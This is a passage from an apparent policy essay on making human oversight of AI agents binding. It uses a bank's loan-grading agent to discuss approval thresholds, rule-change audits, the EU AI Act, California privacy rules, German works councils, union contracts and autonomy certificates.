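| Analysts report a new hazard | Require approval for 90 days while the bank tests it |
| Twelve months without a review | The permission lapses |

Promotion should be slower than demotion because it takes more evidence to show that errors are rare than to notice that they have become common. About 300 consecutive correct cases are needed to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For demotion, the bank could check 50 cases a week and restore approvals after two errors. If the true error rate jumped from 0.5% to 5%, that rule would catch the change within a week 72% of the time. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, the rule would still have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A week of unnecessary approvals seems acceptable when the agent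 grades factory loans, but not when it requests payslips.

Demoting an agent works only if people can take the work back. If an agent grades 400 loans a day, a bank can't return to having people approve every grade when it has only two analysts left and neither has assessed a loan unaided for a year. The bank would be under pressure to ignore its own trigger for demotion. It could test beforehand whether the analysts can keep up by restoring approvals for one unannounced week each year.

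## Who can make the requirement binding?

A permission rule binds the agent because software outside the model can stop a tool call. But administrators at the bank deploying the agent can edit even the best rule, so it doesn't bind the bank and lasts only as long as the bank wants it to.

Suppose analysts must approve every grade on a factory loan. On Tuesday the head of lending has the rule changed from "ask" to "allow", and on Friday has it changed back. An auditor who reads the rules a week later finds nothing wrong. The agent's log contains 300 grades without approvals, but to recognize them as violations, the auditor would have to know which rule was supposed to apply on those days.

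The bank could make this harder by requiring the risk department's consent to any change, keeping every version of the rules, and sending copies to somebody who can't delete them. Surapani and colleagues want a person to be able to trace each consequential action to whoever delegated it, check that it stayed within the authority they gave, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

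Even a perfect record would prove only that the bank changed the rule. The change is a breach only if someone else had a right to hold the bank to the old rule. That right could come from a law, an agreement with workers or a contract with a customer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The credit category covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies. It includes an agent that grades car loans for individuals but probably not one that grades loans to a company that owns a factory, so the Act would be little help to analysts who worry most about factory loans.

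Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do:

| Ability the Act requires | What it could mean for a credit analyst |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Knowing that the agent misreads some scanned accounts |
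| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Learning how many planted errors colleagues approved |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what separates a grade of C from a D |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Changing the grade in the loan system |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the agent without leaving a half-changed file |

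The provider has to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. It is far more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and software could enforce that rule almost as written. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

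According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. An analyst who has an override button but whose manager punishes anyone who slows the queue arguably lacks both authority and support.

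The duty to follow a provider's instructions could give survey answers legal force. A provider could survey analysts about where a person is needed, then require in its instructions that an analyst record a view of the borrower before the agent drafts a memo. Every bank using the product for a high-risk purpose would then have to comply. However, a bank that built its own credit agent would write the instructions it had to follow, because Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent for such a purpose among the ways an organisation can become a provider.

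Workers have a right to information, which is much weaker than a right to decide. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it, but Article 26 doesn't oblige the employer to ask workers what they think. The duty to inform plainly covers staff whom a system monitors or evaluates, a use that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* describes as high-risk because it can affect careers and livelihoods. It is less clear that the duty covers an analyst who supervises an agent that evaluates borrowers.

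Human oversight doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, treat oversight as a condition of complying with the rules, not a way to avoid them. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of software that shortlists job applicants, which is still high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

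None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installed a credit agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until it significantly changed the agent's design, so it will matter a great deal whether replacing the agent's model counts as such a change.

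The same regulation weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. Article 26 still has the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

Once the duties apply, a bank's financial supervisor would normally enforce them. The supervisor might first hear of a problem from a rejected applicant, since deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The supervisor could then check the agent's logs to see whether an approval came before each grade, and use training records and staff rotas to help assess whether the approver had the skill and time to judge the grade. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for loans that can take years to go bad, though financial rules may require a bank to keep them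 longer.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. The authority must consider how many people the breach affected and whether it was deliberate, so switching off approvals for three busy days should cost a bank more than an accidental software fault.

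### California's way out

California defines human involvement more exactly than the EU does, but uses the definition to decide which companies can ignore its rules. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. As Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a company stays outside this definition if a human reviewer meets three conditions:

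1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Companies that don't meet the conditions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They will have to notify people before using the technology, explain its decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out.

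Hiring is a better example here than lending, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that federal rules for banks already cover. Suppose the bank uses an agent to rank applicants for an analyst's job. The rules apply if a recruiter just clicks "approve", but not if the recruiter understands the ranking, reads the applications and can change the order. The employment law firm Littler points out that employers can avoid the rules entirely this way, but that it may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of people for a few jobs.

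The second condition improves on most oversight requirements because reviewers fail it if they could study the evidence but don't. Green's objection still has some force, though. A company can save money by describing a quick click as analysis, and it then won't send the notices that might have made applicants suspicious. The recruiters themselves are the most likely to notice the false description.

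To prove a breach, the privacy agency would need to know which documents the recruiter opened, for how long, and how often the recruiter changed the ranking. Separate employment rules should preserve some of this information. Since October 2025, California employers have had to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

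Fines under the privacy law are about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 for intentional ones, so the total can be large when a company has ranked thousands of applicants. As an example of the scale of enforcement so far, Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reports a penalty against the retailer Tractor Supply, though it concerned other parts of the law. Applicants can't sue under the automated-decision rules, so enforcement depends on public authorities.

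### German works councils

Workers have much more power where the employer needs their representatives' agreement. In Germany, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long applied this right to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

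Co-determination means the employer can't introduce the system alone. If the employer and the council fail to agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision then replaces the agreement. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays the expert.

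The council's right covers the monitoring of workers, not the quality of loans. But a log of which analyst approved which grade, and how quickly, can be used to monitor performance, and so can the results of tests with planted errors. The bank therefore gives the council a say over the system when it collects this evidence that its oversight works.

The council could accept the log on condition that managers never use it in appraisals. It could also ask for fifteen minutes per factory loan, or for a rule that the agent never sets a grade before an analyst has written a view. A conciliation board might decide that some of these demands go beyond monitoring and refuse to impose them, but the bank could still agree to them to avoid a long dispute. A survey of the analysts would help the council choose its demands.

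A works agreement binds the employer directly, and employees can rely on it. Works council members would notice three days without approvals sooner than any regulator, since they work with the analysts and have a legal right to the information they need to check compliance. They could compare the agreement with the agent's log and the history of its rules. A labour court can then order the employer to stop using the system in breach of the agreement. If the employer disobeys, the fine under the Works Constitution Act is at most €10,000 per violation, which would matter much less to a large bank than having to switch off its credit agent.

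The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The company had no access to the data in those accounts, so it couldn't use them to monitor staff. A council would have a much stronger case over an agent that the bank itself runs and logs.

### Union contracts that name the task

Collective agreements can cover much more than monitoring. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract with the studios, which ran until May 2026, set different rules for different uses of AI:

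| Situation | What the 2023 contract required |
|---|---|
| A studio gives a writer AI-generated text to work from | The studio must disclose it, and the text can't reduce the writer's credit |
| A writer wants to use AI | The studio must consent, and the writer must follow its policies |
| A studio wants a writer to use AI | The studio can't require it |

Each of these terms specifies an action and who controls it, so it could almost serve as a permission rule. But the terms protect writers' work, credit and pay without banning studios from generating scripts.

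A writer ordered to use ChatGPT would know immediately, and the email giving the order would be good evidence. A studio that passed off AI-generated text as a person's draft would be harder to catch, because the proof would probably be in the studio's own files. The union can take disputes to arbitration, where the studio risks paying damages.

The contract between the news company Politico and its journalists' union required 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect members' jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of political events, and it later offered subscribers a tool that generated reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated both requirements.

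"Human oversight" is vague, but the union could point to mistakes in published text that an editor should have caught. Its case would have been harder to make if an editor had clicked "approve" on each summary. A bank's loan memos aren't published, so its analysts' contract would need to give their union access to the logs.

Unions commonly survey members before they negotiate, so their answers about AI can lead to contract terms. Negotiators decide which answers become demands and which demands to drop, and members vote on the resulting contract. In 2023, 99% of the Writers Guild of America members who voted approved their contract.

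### Customers and certificates

Customers can also bind a deployer. A chain of car dealers that sends buyers to the bank for loans could insist that an analyst approve every refusal. Its contract could give it quarterly access to the approval records and the history of the rules, and provide for a reduced fee or termination if the bank breaks the promise. Only a customer the bank is afraid to lose would get such terms, and that customer would have to know how to read the records.

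Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy so that each customer would not have to test it. The developer would present its evidence as an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety cases engineers use to argue that a system is safe. The certificate would be stored with the agent's other data, where other developers and other agents could check it.

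Certification could fit well with a survey about roles. If a bank's analysts want to advise the agent during the work instead of just approving its results, the bank could buy only agents certified at level 3 (user as consultant) or below.

A certificate describes the agent that the developer submitted, though, and doesn't cover what a deployer does with it afterwards. If the bank gave the agent a tool for editing the loan database, the certificate might need renewing, but the certifier would have no obvious way to find out. Feng and colleagues don't propose continuous monitoring or penalties, so the dealers' contract would have to provide for both. For example, it could require the bank to report every new tool and let an auditor compare those reports with the agent's log.

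Feng and colleagues also give a good reason not to rely on the level alone. An agent that can do something dangerous after a user's simple approval poses a similar risk to one that does it unaided.

### A veto for the people who answer

All of these options depend on someone other than the respondents, such as a provider, a works council or a customer. A bank could instead promise its analysts that it will follow their answers. The surveys by Shao, Wheeler, Ranjit and their colleagues were research projects, and no employer had made such a promise. Yan's study came closer, because software enforced the rules that participants chose, but only for a simulated assistant.

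One objection to a binding survey is that it lets respondents overrule their employer, even on something as minor as a payslip request. *From Tool to Agent* notes that the person working with an AI system may not have chosen its autonomy level or bear formal responsibility for the consequences. Not having chosen the level is a reason to give workers more say, but their answers can't be the only ones that count when others bear that responsibility.

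Using a survey to make the decision also leaves the bank with no one to negotiate with. If the bank offered to halve the analysts' caseload in return for fewer approvals, a works council could accept, but a survey completed in March would give the analysts no way to respond. Council members also have to defend their choices to the colleagues who elected them, while survey respondents are usually anonymous.

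The usual reply is that people stop answering honestly if consultation has no effect. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel found some evidence for part of this. Employees spoke up less when they believed their manager had no intention of considering their views. The study shows silence rather than dishonesty, but silence would also harm a bank that relies on analysts to report hazards.

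People may not need a guarantee that their answers will change the rules, however. For *Consequentiality* (2014), Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and John List held yes-or-no votes on a purchase and varied the chance that the result would count. People voted much the same way as long as the result had some chance of counting, but differently when it had none. If this carries over to the workplace, the bank needs to give answers a real chance of changing the rules, but doesn't have to follow every answer.

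The yes-or-no format also removes the incentive to exaggerate. An analyst who wants a little more involvement can overstate it on a five-point scale, but when the question is "Should the agent wait for an analyst before it sends a refusal?", the only way to support an approval requirement is to vote yes. Analysts could still vote yes to protect their jobs, so the bank can't treat the result as proof that approval is needed.

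The objection seems right if the survey result is binding by itself, but much weaker if the result only requires the employer to respond. The bank could agree with its works council or union that a majority vote to require approval for a named action takes effect at once. The bank would then have 30 days to accept the rule permanently or publish its reasons and test results for rejecting it. If the analysts still disagreed, a neutral person would decide within another 30 days. The analysts would have much less power than a veto would give them, because they could delay a change by two months at most.

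Every analyst who voted would know if the bank missed the deadline, and the published question, the vote count and the lack of a reply would prove it. The agreement should also set the penalty in advance. The simplest penalty would be to keep the approval rule in force until the bank answers. Someone outside the lending department would control the setting.
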